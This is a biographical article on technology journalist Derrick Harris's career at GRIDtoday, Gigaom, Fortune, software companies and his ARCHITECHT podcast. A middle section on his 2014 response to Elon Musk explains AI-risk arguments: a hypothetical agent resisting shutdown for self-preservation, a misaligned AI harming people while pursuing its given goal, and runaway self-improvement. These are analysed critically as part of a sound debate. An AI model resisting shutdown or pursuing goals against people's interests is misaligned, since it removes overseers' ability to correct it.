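# Derrick Harris: from technology reporter at Gigaom and Fortune to editor at Andreessen Horowitz

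## Who is Derrick Harris, and how did he come to cover cloud computing and big data?

Derrick Harris is an American technology writer and editor who covered business computing as a journalist from at least 2005 until 2015. He is now an editor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and publishes its own articles and podcasts.

According to a16z, Harris has a bachelor's degree in print journalism and a law degree from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The firm doesn't date either degree. The only reporting job it names is at Gigaom, a technology news site where he covered cloud computing, data and AI. He had begun to specialize earlier, at a small trade publication called GRIDtoday, where he covered grid computing, a technology that never spread as widely as its sellers had hoped.

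### GRIDtoday and On-Demand Enterprise

Grid computing links many computers so that they can work on large jobs together. Nextgov's *FAQS* (2005) traces the idea to academic research in the mid-1990s. Organizations began building grids for scientific and technical work around 2000, and by 2005 technology watchers expected grids to become a standard part of mainstream computing. That had largely not happened in company data centers, and GRIDtoday reported on the vendors and researchers who were trying to change this.

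The earliest dated record of Harris there is his 21 November 2005 interview with Songnian Zhou, co-founder and chief executive of Platform Computing, about the company's new partnerships with Microsoft, IBM and HP (Harris, 2005). The introduction calls Harris the editor of GRIDtoday, so he had started by then, but the exact date is not on public record. He also wrote a weekly column that mixed news with opinion. In the issue of 30 April 2007, for example, Harris (2007) discussed volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their idle PCs to research projects. He thought the work valuable but argued that UD, a company then trying to remake itself as a seller of virtualization software, might have a better use for the resources it devoted to volunteer computing.

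A longer column, from 19 November 2007, shows how he worked. It is on HPCwire (2007), a supercomputing news site that holds many of GRIDtoday's old articles. Harris had spent a day at that year's supercomputing conference in Reno, Nevada, and attended a panel about supercomputers and grids. Francine Berman of the San Diego Supercomputer Center told the audience to pick the right tool for each job. Michael Resch of the High Performance Computing Center Stuttgart compared supercomputers to power plants and the grid to the power lines. Harris's favorite speaker was Satoshi Matsuoka of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who proposed pooling supercomputers and letting people use them remotely, much as they use a website without knowing which machine serves it. Matsuoka wanted this to replace the old aim of making PCs work like supercomputers. Harris called the proposal a grand idea that should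 not be too hard to carry out.

It was also close to what the industry was starting to call cloud computing. In the same column, Harris wrote that the phrase was "officially the new buzzword", citing IBM's new "Blue Cloud" products and Google and Yahoo's efforts to bring the subject to universities.

The other half of the column drew on a panel of corporate technology chiefs. Wal-Mart's Nancy Stewart described a single data table with 400 billion rows, growing toward more than a trillion, and said the company built about 80 percent of its software itself. Kevin Humphries of FedEx complained that too few people had the skills to run the company's increasingly interconnected systems. Harris was not very sympathetic and asked why FedEx did not pay universities to teach those skills.

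Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over a network, as needed, instead of owning the machines. A customer can rent 1,000 servers for one hour at the price of one server for 1,000 hours. Armbrust and co-authors (2010) called this elasticity, with no premium for large scale, unprecedented in the history of information technology. They also acknowledged widespread confusion about what "cloud computing" covered, and quoted Larry Ellison, then chief executive of Oracle, complaining that the industry had redefined it to include everything it already did.

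GRIDtoday was already covering rented computing before it became On-Demand Enterprise in 2008. An unsigned Labor Day column on HPCwire, which gives no year, offers readers news from the "on-demand ecosystem" and introduces a feature on companies that host grids for customers who would rather not manage them. The name changed after 4 February, since STAC's *GridToday*, a press listing from a technology research company, shows an article of that date under the old title.

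In a summer 2008 post, Harris wrote that he had had his fill of cloud computing for a while and that the truth lay somewhere between its admirers and its critics. He judged it "not ready for primetime just yet" in large companies, which he expected to use it for testing, but thought small ones might rely on it for real work. On 19 December 2008, On-Demand Enterprise froze its site and laid off its editorial staff, including Harris.

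### The interviews of January 2009

The following month Harris explained his thinking in a two-part interview on Data Center Dialog, a blog by an employee of the data-center company Cassatt. On 27 January Fry (2009), in *Derrick Harris interview*, asked what had convinced him that the cloud was worth covering. Harris answered that it first matches and then "blows away" what grid vendors had offered a few years earlier. Those vendors had promised capacity on demand, like a utility, but only certain types of application benefited, and only after being adapted to run on a grid. Grids suit work such as a simulation that splits into thousands of independent runs, but many everyday business programs are harder to split. Harris thought the cloud extended the same promise to many more applications, with more flexibility and far less rebuilding.

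This argument is about the cost of adoption and does not depend on cloud machines being faster. It also explains why Harris could be skeptical of the products yet confident that the cloud would become "all but ubiquitous", though he would not guess when. He warned large vendors against making their platforms too cumbersome or proprietary, because the cloud's appeal came from its simplicity and openness.

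Harris was less sure that the recession would push organizations to the cloud. Vendors and some analysts were presenting the cloud as the savior of technology budgets, and he found the logic sound. But he suspected that many organizations would change nothing during the downturn, fearing that a failed experiment could be fatal. Start-ups were the exception, because credit was scarce and renting computers kept their costs manageable while they built a product.

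Three days later, Fry (2009) suggested to Harris in *How one editor cuts through the cloud computing hype* that the whole field was overhyped. "Over-scrutinized maybe, but definitely not overhyped," Harris replied. He thought some commentators expected products in their infancy to be as mature as the systems they might replace. He did see too much coverage at the edges of the subject, where writers applied the word "cloud" to ordinary software delivered over the web and even to iPhone apps, whose users hardly thought of themselves as doing cloud computing. He responded by concentrating on commercial use and separating cloud computing from cloud services, though he dreaded having to decide where to draw that line.

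Harris partly blamed the economy for On-Demand Enterprise's failure, since a lack of advertising revenue will kill any publication. He also cited growing competition from other outlets covering the same topics, and the switch from the established GRIDtoday to what was essentially a new publication. The switch had been a known risk, but he still considered it the right decision.

Fry then brought up a survey in which Cassatt's respondents said they got most of their information on data-center energy efficiency from vendors. Harris was not surprised. He said vendors were an abundant source, "albeit biased", and filled a gap left by the press. News publications were debating whether a new approach could work at all, while people who ran computer systems wanted to know how to use it and would learn from anyone who could tell them. He still wanted reporters to question vendors, and he thought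 a publication should make sure a trend was real before printing advice about it. It matters a little that Harris was talking to a vendor's employee, but he was also criticizing his own trade. He later made a living producing editorial material for software companies.

### Gigaom and the big data years

When the interview appeared, Harris was about to join Gigaom, which the journalist Om Malik had founded in 2006. His start date and exact title there are not on record. *Derrick Harris*, his profile on the technology product listing site Product Hunt, says only "former Gigaom writer", and a16z gives the subjects he covered but no title. Gigaom's archive of articles has been offline, according to *A tip for media companies* by Mathew Ingram, a senior writer at the site from 2010 to 2015. This is one reason the record is thin, and much of what Harris wrote there is now easiest to find where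 other people quoted it.

His second major subject at Gigaom was big data, the storage and analysis of data sets too large for conventional databases. In the early 2010s companies often did this with Hadoop, a free, open-source program. *How a little open source project came to dominate big data* (Noyes, 2014) explains that Hadoop lets companies store and process data on clusters of commodity hardware. It cuts a large file into blocks and spreads copies of them over many cheap machines. Each machine processes the blocks it holds, and the program combines the results into one answer. The principle would have been familiar to Harris, a former editor of GRIDtoday, because a grid also divides one job among many computers.

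In March 2013 Gigaom ran a four-part series on Hadoop. Harris wrote "The history of Hadoop: From 4 nodes to the future of data", the opening of which was reproduced in *The history of Hadoop* (Durusau, 2013). Hadoop was by then about ten years old, depending on how one defined its birth. Harris described how it had grown from a hoped-for solution to Yahoo's search-engine problems into a general-purpose computing platform. *The History of Hadoop* (Davis, 2013), a summary of the series for the software company Pivotal, traced Hadoop to Nutch, an open-source search engine started in 2002 by Doug Cutting, a developer working in his spare time, and Mike Cafarella, a graduate student at the University of Washington. Hadoop was named after a toy elephant that belonged to Cutting's son.

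Harris was as interested in the market as in the software. He cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that Hadoop software would be worth $813 million in 2016, but said this was probably very low. He counted dozens of start-ups and hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital since 2008, when Cloudera, a company that sold Hadoop products, was founded. Gigaom later reported that Cloudera alone had closed a $900 million financing round, which gave the chipmaker Intel an 18 percent stake. The round did not prove IDC wrong, because investment is not revenue, but it shows how much investors were willing to put into the technology that Harris covered.

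The same Gigaom listing, which has no bylines, gives a sense of the site's data coverage. Much of it was about start-ups raising money, being bought or running out of cash. Other items described what companies did with their data. The travel site Orbitz, for instance, had found that Mac users spent about $20 more a night on hotels than Windows users.

Specialists read Harris's reporting and sometimes disagreed with it. The analyst who writes DBMS2, a blog about databases, pointed readers to Harris's report on Accumulo, a database that the start-up Sqrrl was selling. Another time, Harris suspected that MapR, a Hadoop vendor, had released customer figures in response to a DBMS2 post about its rival Hortonworks. The analyst guessed that Harris was wrong and called MapR's press release "a monument to vagueness".

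AI was Harris's third subject at Gigaom. Much of the excitement about AI came from deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Scientific American's *Deep Learning Is the A.I. Breakthrough We've Been Waiting For* describes such a network as layers of artificial neurons, each of which performs a different operation on the input, such as an image to be classified. Training these networks takes a great deal of data and computing power, so a reporter who covered big data could move easily to AI. By August 2014 Harris was commenting on Elon Musk's fears about AI, in an article that Low (2014) reposted.

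### The closure of Gigaom

Gigaom closed on 9 March 2015. Its managers announced in a final post that the company could not pay its creditors in full and that all operations had ceased. Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, reported that the company made its money from research, news and conferences. News earned the least, but it brought in readers who might buy a ticket or a subscription. The Hadoop series had worked this way, with Harris telling readers that its third part would open the discussion for Gigaom's data conference in New York later that month.

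Gigaom claimed 6.5 million readers, according to AFP's *Longtime tech news blog Gigaom folds* (2015). Ingram, who had joined when the company had 12 people, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Exit interview* (2015) that an audience that size would have made Gigaom a market leader a few years earlier. By 2015 the largest competitors had several times as many readers, and Gigaom, with more than 70 employees, was too big to survive as a small specialist publication. Ingram thought the problem was research and events, which earned too little to support a company of that size, rather than the journalism. Conference prices had also come under pressure as the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and others entered the business.

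Gigaom had taken $8 million in venture capital the year before, and Ingram told Digiday that its research arm was missing "quite aggressive" targets. Fortune (2015) reported that the company had also borrowed as much as $10 million while it was unprofitable, and that its creditors helped to trigger the shutdown. Ingram thought that venture capital was partly to blame but that many people were ignoring the loans, which Gigaom did not generate enough cash to service.

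Much of this explanation comes from one man, who says he had no warning of the end. But *A Story on Gigaom's Fall* (O'Hara, 2015) quotes the technology site Re/code, whose sources said that managers and investors had known of serious danger for more than two months, and that backers had spent at least a year putting in millions more and replacing executives. Both accounts include a shortage of cash. By March, Gigaom could not afford to hold its data conference, which was due the following week at a list price of $1,255.50 a ticket.

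Gigaom was the second publication Harris had worked for that closed for lack of money in a little over six years. *Derrick Harris*, his author page at the business magazine Fortune, lists an article on Google's new facial recognition system dated 17 March 2015, eight days after Gigaom shut down.

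## What did he write about AI and its risks as a journalist?

Harris gave his fullest account of AI risk in an August 2014 Gigaom article, "When data becomes dangerous: Why Elon Musk is right and wrong about AI". He argued that people had more to fear from governments and companies applying AI to their personal data than from machines taking over. His 2015 articles for Fortune mostly fit that view, though they are lighter in tone and less critical of advertisers.

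### The answer to Elon Musk

Over the first weekend of August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both posts. In the first, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

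Harris replied almost at once. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, cited the article in his review of Bostrom's book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). The web address in his reference contains the date 4 August 2014, but the reference also prints "April 4", which must be a mistake, because Harris was answering a post Musk made after that date. The article is easiest to read on Jonathan Low's blog, where he reposted it on 22 August.

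Harris called the idea of humans becoming subservient to AI "a bit absurd", a view he based mostly on talking with machine-learning experts and reading their research. He wrote that building a system that excelled at even a mundane task, such as recognizing dog breeds, took hard manual work, and that so-called self-learning systems still needed a lot of human tuning. Making separate systems work together to form anything like a human idea of reality would be harder still. He concluded that superintelligence would probably arise only if people set out to build it. He did not rule that out, since people had built nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought it "entirely preventable".

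He was more worried about a company that owned many narrow systems, each very good at one task. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo were leading the research, and he expected a privacy backlash once they used it for advertising. They might choose ads based on a user's photos, messages or what a phone's microphone picked up. Harris also mentioned predictions that companies would manipulate people into a certain mood and then show them products they were more likely to buy in that mood. Thermostats and cars would add to the data. Harris therefore considered Musk an awkward messenger, because Tesla's cars generated enormous amounts of data that the company kept to itself.

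Harris worried more about governments than about advertisers. Better data allows better profiling, which helps the police but could also hurt an innocent man who keeps strange hours, makes odd web searches and often visits "the union office and the Halal butcher". Harris noted that companies and governments sometimes work together, and cited a child-pornography case involving Google that had become public that Monday. He believed Google's assurance that it was not scanning for other crimes, but he expected agencies to be tempted to widen the search as companies collected more data and got better at analyzing it.

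The remedies he proposed were all rules about data. He wanted clearer and more specific privacy terms, and supported proposals to hold companies to what their users expected. He suggested tagging data with its accepted uses, so that an auditor, a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer could easily spot a violation. He also wanted stricter limits on what governments could obtain from service providers without a warrant. He argued that penalties should be proportional to the harm, unlike class-action settlements in which "lawyers get rich and consumers get nothing".

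At the end of the article, Harris said he expected AI research to speed up over the following decade and produce some really big breakthroughs. He conceded that people might even start to see signs that Musk's future was "actually plausible".

### How well the argument holds up

Brundage criticized the article, listing it among op-eds that claimed to debunk Musk and others by, for example, pointing to the limits of current AI. He wrote that such pieces often missed a key point of the book, which is that making highly intelligent AI safe could be hard enough to justify serious research now, even if such AI is decades away. The criticism is fair for the first half of the article, where Harris calls superintelligence unlikely "in the foreseeable future" without asking how long the preparations would take. In Harris's defense, he was answering two tweets, and the book was not due out in the United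 States until September. He described it as forthcoming and did not discuss its reasoning.

That reasoning depends on two claims about goals. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012)的 *The Superintelligent Will* states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Even the grass counter has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not finish counting if they did.

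In Bostrom's account, an AI could do terrible damage by pursuing the goal its designers gave it, even if it didn't resent them. Brundage quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Harris's description of beings "smart enough to turn on us" suggests a revolt instead.

The argument also depends on a machine becoming powerful before anyone can correct it. Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). At first people supply the effort. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system mainly improves itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast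 enough to cancel the extra effort. Harris's remarks about human tuning show that AI in 2014 was well short of the crossover point, but they give little reason to think it would stay there.

Other skeptics made a stronger case. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, regards intelligence as a collection of many good mental modules, with "no one place to improve it". He therefore can't see how one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. His argument is close to Harris's point about separate systems, but it would still apply after the systems became much more capable. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction.

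Instrumental convergence is also disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody has yet stated the thesis, as it applies to power, in formal terms that are both general and satisfactory, or argued for it formally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defenses of the thesis fail to establish a version strong enough to support the fear that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. These objections weaken Bostrom's case more than anything Harris wrote, because they would hold however capable the machines became.

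Harris took comfort from the idea that people would have to build a superintelligence on purpose. That is reassuring only if nobody wants to build one or somebody can stop those who do. His comparison to nuclear weapons weakens his argument, since governments built them on purpose and efforts at prevention came later. Several AI companies now say they aim to build superintelligence. A company can also deliberately build a very capable system but fail to give it the goals it intended, which is the failure Bostrom's book is about.

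Harris's technical premises are now out of date. In 2014 he could reasonably describe the field as a set of separate tools, each of which experts had to work hard to build. In 2026 a single model can write software, interpret pictures and prove theorems, and the companies that make such models use them in their own research. People still do a good deal of the tuning, but that is now weak evidence that more general systems are far away. His closing forecast of big breakthroughs within a decade has held up better than his reasons for doubting Musk.

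Nobody has settled whether the rest of Bostrom's scenario would follow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys the debate and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers defends an influential argument for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. It also cites skeptics, who answer that such arguments often rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth or about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice.

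Harris's proposals would work well against the dangers he had in mind. An agency can't profile someone from his web searches if it can't get them, and a tag stating what a company may do with a photo would make misuse easier to prove. It is much harder to defend his claim that the likelihood of Musk's scenario had "everything to do with" the laws on personal data. A company could follow all his rules and still train a dangerously capable system on public text, or on data the system generates itself. The risk of surveillance also doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence.

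### Fortune in 2015

Fortune lists 33 articles by Harris. One is from 17 March 2015, and the other 32 are from 2 to 30 September that year, slightly more than one a day. A note under the March article describes him as a freelance writer. The list doesn't include his position in September or a reason for the gap of more than five months.

Much of his September work continued his Gigaom reporting. In Fortune, he explained why Cloudera was moving from MapReduce, Hadoop's original method of processing data, to a newer program called Spark. He also covered a data center that the Chinese company Alibaba cooled with lake water, and a computer that could pass high school geometry. Later in the month, Fortune published his pieces on Ford's use of data from connected cars, quantum computing at Google and NASA, and Tinder's use of data to improve its matches.

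Harris had already raised the concern about surveillance in March. In *Google*, Harris (2015) reported on FaceNet, a face-recognition system that three Google researchers had just described in a paper. On a standard test of whether two pictures show the same person, FaceNet was right nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with the 97.5 percent Harris cited for humans. It could also put a name to a face and pick out the faces that looked most alike. Harris pointed out that this was only research, but he thought it brought the surveillance computers of television dramas much closer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was already looking into deep learning to make sense of intercepted communications, and Harris guessed that FaceNet would excite the agency.

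On 30 September, Harris (2015) returned to what data can reveal about people in *How you talk on Twitter can tell the world how much money you make*, which described a study of more than 10 million tweets by about 5,100 British users. The researchers, led by one from the University of Pennsylvania, grouped users by the jobs in their profiles, worked out the average income for each profession, and looked for the language most typical of each income level. Better-paid users wrote more about politics and corporations and sounded more fearful, while lower-paid users swore more. Since the incomes were averages for a profession, the study can't show that tweets reveal what a particular person earns. Harris was more interested in the general trend, and warned that online posts create "new ways to discriminate and invade privacy" as companies or criminals learn more about the people who write them.

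Nine days earlier he had been much gentler with advertisers. In *What if those ads you're blocking were actually useful?*, Harris (2015) complained that he still saw ads for things he did not want or had already bought. He hoped that publishers and data scientists would make ads less annoying and more relevant, and wondered whether people would then bother to block them. He did not mention that more relevant ads usually require knowing more about the person who sees them, which had troubled him in 2014.

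On 23 September Fortune ran his interview with Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had earlier helped create the Google Brain project. In *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world just yet*, Ng told Harris (2015) that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system studies many inputs paired with the right outputs, such as emails labelled "spam", and learns to predict the output for new inputs. Ng called this a very narrow form of learning, which was one reason he thought the "super-intelligence hype" was overblown. He said that humans also learn by looking at the world, which computers could do only in rudimentary ways.

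Ng credited much of the recent progress to more computing power and more data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and fuel. A rocket needs a lot of both to go far. He thought fear of superintelligence might just have peaked, but added that he might be wrong. His point about supervised learning is now outdated, because large language models do much of their learning from unlabeled text, by predicting what comes next.

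These are Ng's opinions. Harris's introduction says that Ng explains why worries about an AI apocalypse are "probably overblown". This summarizes Ng's view without quite endorsing it. Harris did ask whether it was fair to say that mainstream AI was more about recognizing patterns than about building computers that think like humans. Fortune China later republished the same interview with a Chinese translation.

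Harris had given his own opinion on 10 September, the day after Apple announced a television box that viewers could control by voice. In *Apple TV highlights how far AI has come*, Harris (2015) dismissed comparisons between deep learning and the brain as thin, and instead described such systems as very good at recognizing patterns. He added that they were already better than people at telling dog breeds apart, which he had used thirteen months earlier as an example of how much labor a simple AI task required.

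Harris did not think AI was creative. He was unimpressed by a program that assembled rap lyrics from existing songs and by IBM's recipe-writing system, whose Austrian Chocolate Burrito one reviewer had called the worst burrito he had ever eaten. Harris argued that AI would help people find films and music but could not yet make them, and that it would be "a while" before he watched a good movie made by Siri, Apple's voice assistant. AI systems now generate songs and video on request, though whether any has made a good movie is a matter of taste.

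## What did he do between journalism and venture capital?

After his last articles for Fortune in September 2015, Harris worked for software companies, mostly in content marketing. He was at Mesosphere by that November and later at VMware, which he left for Andreessen Horowitz. The evidence that he also worked at Replicated and Pivotal is weaker. For part of this time he published ARCHITECHT, his own newsletter and podcast on cloud computing, AI and data science.

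This list of employers is probably incomplete. According to a16z's short biography, *More About Derrick*, he managed "various content marketing functions" at a handful of business software companies, some young and some publicly traded. It names only VMware.

Content marketing means articles, podcasts and guides that a company publishes to inform possible customers and win their business. The daily work can look a lot like journalism, since both involve interviewing experts and explaining difficult subjects. But a news site earns money from advertising, subscriptions or, in Gigaom's case, research and conferences, and its editors decide what to publish. A software company pays for content marketing because it hopes to sell more software, and its managers make the final decision about what to publish. Content marketers also write mainly for potential customers, while reporters write for anyone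 who follows the subject.

Such material can still be accurate and useful, because a guide full of mistakes would embarrass the company that published it. Bias is more likely to show in what the company leaves out, such as a rival's better product or the option of buying nothing. As a journalist in 2009, Harris had called vendors an abundant but biased source.

### Mesosphere

Florian Leibert, Ben Hindman and Tobias Knaup founded Mesosphere in 2013. *Mesosphere*, a Stanford business school case study (Siegel and Kissick, 2016), explains that the company combined its own software with the open-source program Apache Mesos to make a "datacenter operating system". An ordinary operating system shares one computer's processor and memory among programs. Mesosphere's product did the same for a whole data center, so developers did not have to choose which machines would run their programs.

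Levine (2014), in *Mesosphere*, contrasted this with virtualization, which divides one large server into several virtual ones. Virtualization made sense when servers were growing and most programs were not. By 2014 many applications were too big for any single machine, so Mesosphere combined machines into a common pool. Mesos came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Leibert had helped bring it into full use at Twitter, where it ran almost all of the company's infrastructure by then.

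Peter Levine of a16z announced that he would join Mesosphere's board. OStatic's *Mesosphere's Ben Hindman on the Need for a Data Center OS* (2015) lists a16z among the investors in a $36 million funding round that Mesosphere had announced by January 2015. Harris therefore worked for a company that a16z had backed well before he joined the firm, though there is no evidence that one job led to the other.

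Three interviews survive from his time there. The first took place at Structure, a computing infrastructure conference in San Francisco, and SiliconANGLE's *Initial excitement around new tech doesn't always predict success* (2015) reported it on 20 November. Harris recalled that when the conference began, the choice had been between VMware's virtualization software and no virtualization. His main example of a product that had not lived up to the excitement around it was OpenStack, open-source software for building a cloud, which many large companies had backed as an alternative to Amazon and VMware. He said it "hasn't proven to be that panacea in most cases".

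In 2009 Harris complained that critics expected too much of new cloud products. In 2015 he said which of those products had fallen short. He was then working for Mesosphere, which had its own approach to running data centers, and SiliconANGLE identified him as an employee of the company.

On 27 January 2016, Harris discussed technology journalism on the programming podcast Software Engineering Daily. The episode, *Mesosphere and Tech Journalism with Derrick Harris* (2016), gives his job as "tech evangelist", someone who explains and promotes a company's technology to outsiders. Harris said that the business of technology and "the technology of technology" were converging, and that there was room for publications without "decades of technical debt". Technical debt is a programmers' term for old shortcuts and design choices that make software harder to change. He seems to have meant that a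 new publication could cover business and engineering together without the habits of an established one, and within a year he was running a new publication himself.

The third interview, Rocketship.fm's *Derrick Harris of Mesophere* (24 July 2016), is the last dated evidence of him at Mesosphere. He discussed how companies that collect a lot of data and analyze it quickly can personalize their services and gain an advantage over competitors. Two years earlier, he had warned about what companies might do with such data. The podcast's summary does not mention privacy, but it is only three sentences long, so he may well have raised it.

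### ARCHITECHT

The first episode of the ARCHITECHT podcast came out on 5 January 2017. Harris hosted it with Barb Darrow of Fortune, and the episode notes (ARCHITECHT, 2017) list his affiliation as "ArchiTECHt", the original spelling. That suggests the publication already existed in some form, but the newsletter's start date is not on record. If it began with the podcast, it was more than a year old when it launched on Product Hunt on 4 March 2018. By then, according to Product Hunt's *ARCHITECHT newsletter* (2018), it came out twice a week with links to the main news in AI, cloud computing and data science, plus analysis and interviews.

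A typical podcast episode combined a long interview with a discussion of the week's news. The first guest was Mike Driscoll, chief executive of the start-up Metamarkets, who talked about coming to terms with cloud lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a provider once a company's software depends on it. Andrew Ng, whom Harris had interviewed for Fortune, appeared on 2 February. According to ARCHITECHT's notes, they discussed voice control, the Chinese market's effect on language technology, and whether anyone could make deep learning software that ordinary businesses would use.

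On 6 April Harris interviewed Jay Kreps, who created Kafka, an open-source system that carries a continuous stream of records, such as clicks or payments, from one program to another. Kreps had co-founded Confluent to build a business on it. According to ARCHITECHT, they also discussed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn and how companies use real-time data. That October, Kreps's co-founder Neha Narkhede explained on the show how Kafka had grown from a way of passing messages into a central part of many applications, including some that feed data to machine-learning systems.

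Anthony Goldbloom, co-founder and chief executive of Kaggle, appeared three weeks after Kreps. Google had recently bought Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions. Goldbloom discussed what the purchase meant for the company, which techniques suited which jobs, and how data science had changed since Kaggle began. In the news segment, according to ARCHITECHT, Harris and Darrow talked about 5,600 open jobs at Amazon's cloud business and the state of OpenStack. They also discussed a claim by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, that it could overtake Amazon's within five years, though it did not.

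Darrow co-hosted ARCHITECHT often but not always. She was still a co-host on *Episode 25*, which covered how Amazon's $14 billion purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods was affecting competition in cloud computing.

By July 2017 Harris had a separate AI program, first called the AI and Robot Show and soon just the AI Show. It usually appeared on a Friday, the day after the main podcast. He co-hosted it with Signe Brewster, who mostly interviewed robotics researchers, while his own guests tended to work on the infrastructure and business of AI. On 21 July, for example, the ARCHITECHT guest was Sharan Narang, a Baidu engineer, who described the company's tests of how well chips from different manufacturers ran deep learning.

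### AI's risks and regulation on the podcast

The episode notes list topics but seldom give Harris's opinions, so they are weak evidence of what he thought. The episode closest in subject to his 2014 article on Elon Musk is the AI Show of 18 August 2017, with Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas of Fast.ai, which offers free courses in deep learning. According to ARCHITECHT, their subjects included the threat of job losses and how seriously to take Musk's warnings. Harris, Brewster and a third host, Chris Albrecht, then discussed optimistic forecasts about automation and jobs, and an OpenAI bot that played the video game Dota 2.

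The show repeated the interview on 30 May 2018. An unsigned note from ARCHITECHT (2018) called it "particularly timely" because of the continuing discussion about AI and the economy and a debate over the limits of deep learning. The note didn't mention Musk's warnings as a reason to listen again. Harris probably wrote it, since the show was his own, and if so, he was still focused on more immediate problems than superintelligence.

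In October 2018 Harris interviewed Tim Hwang, director of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of Harvard and MIT centers. They discussed how to avoid algorithmic bias (unfair treatment of some groups of people), how to collect data sensibly, and particular concerns in banking, criminal law and consumer products. That December Harris talked with Jean-Michel Franco of Talend, which sells data-integration software, about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. According to ARCHITECHT, they discussed how companies were coping with its rules on how they use data, where they keep it and how they secure it.

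The GDPR generally requires a company to specify why it collects personal data and not to use the data for incompatible purposes. This requirement is close to Harris's 2014 proposal to tag data with its accepted uses, though it is unknown whether Harris drew the connection himself. Franco, a product marketing director, had a product to sell to companies that needed to comply.

Harris put out 84 episodes of the main podcast in 103 weeks. In the last, released on 26 December 2018, Sunny Gupta, the head of Apptio, explained how companies spend money on the cloud.

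### Pivotal and VMware

Less than three months later, Harris was writing for a corporate blog that now belongs to VMware. His earliest datable post is from 18 March 2019, and he published 36 between then and 27 March 2020. VMware started in virtualization, but its Tanzu unit, where a16z says he managed editorial and content, sells tools for "cloud-native" software, which is designed for the cloud from the start. Developers usually build this software from many small services and put each in a container, a package that holds a program and whatever it needs to run. Kubernetes, an open-source system that originated at Google, starts, stops and moves the containers across many machines.

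Harris probably joined Pivotal and became a VMware employee when VMware bought the company, though a16z does not mention Pivotal. Pivotal sold a platform on which large companies could build and run their own software, and VMware completed the purchase at the end of 2019. The archive of VMware Tanzu (2019) still has posts from spring 2019 under the heading "Pivotal Blog". On 31 July 2019, the day Harris introduced a publication called Intersect, VMware Tanzu also carried an interview about Pivotal's "partnership with VMware", so the two were still separate companies. His posts continue through the purchase without a break.

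Intersect was for readers who needed to "get up to speed on all things cloud-native", as Harris (2019) put it in a headline. It was still active the following March, when a VMware podcast about Tanzu listed both Intersect and Harris among the accounts to follow (Play Podcasts, 2020). Harris also introduced readers to Kafka, Kubernetes and the database MongoDB in 15-minute installments. Kafka and Kubernetes had been regular subjects on his podcast.

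Some of the work was plainly promotional. The headline of a June 2019 customer story described Dick's Sporting Goods as "Poised to Continue its Successful Digital Transformation Journey", which would have been out of place at Gigaom. Other pieces read more like business magazine columns. Harris (2019) told readers not to "jump into AI without doing your homework" and cited Uber as evidence that AI was "more about automation than revolution". In August 2019, he advised companies to start small and choose their AI projects carefully.

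These headlines fit his journalism, which had described AI as a set of narrow tools that took hard work to build. They also suited his employer, Pivotal, whose customers were large, cautious companies. A March 2019 headline about "the limits of DIY distributed systems" suited Pivotal too, since it sold a ready-made alternative. The headlines do not show how much Pivotal influenced his choice of subject, and he may simply have found a job where his opinions were welcome.

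By early 2020 Harris was writing about the economics of cloud-native software and how executives could help their companies adopt it. In a post on 27 March, he traced ten years of development from Cloud Foundry, the open-source platform behind Pivotal's main product, to Tanzu.

### Replicated and the podcast's return

ARCHITECHT returned on 17 July 2020, after almost 19 months, with an interview with Grant Miller, co-founder and chief executive of Replicated. The only evidence that Harris worked for Replicated is his undated Product Hunt profile, which reads "Replicated & Architecht". That line gives no job title or dates, and he may have left long before the interview.

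Replicated helps software companies serve customers who would rather run a program on their own machines than use it over the web. Software Engineering Daily (2021) explains that preparing a special version for such a customer was often too expensive for both sides. A container runs much the same way wherever it is installed, so Replicated could offer ready-made components for installing and managing these private copies. By 2021, fifty of the Fortune 100 companies were managing applications with its products.

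Miller and Harris discussed the dangers of relying too heavily on software delivered over the web, and how laws such as the GDPR were making companies reconsider where they kept user data. Both concerns give companies a reason to buy what Replicated sells. Four more episodes followed, on workplace mental health care, data integration, data-science tools and AI for businesses. The last episode listed is from 9 December 2020.

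### How independent was ARCHITECHT?

There is no record of an employer owning, funding or approving ARCHITECHT. It is also unclear how much of 2017 and 2018 Harris spent on another company's payroll. The published description of Miller's episode doesn't mention any connection between Harris and Replicated, but he could have told listeners about one at the start of the recording.

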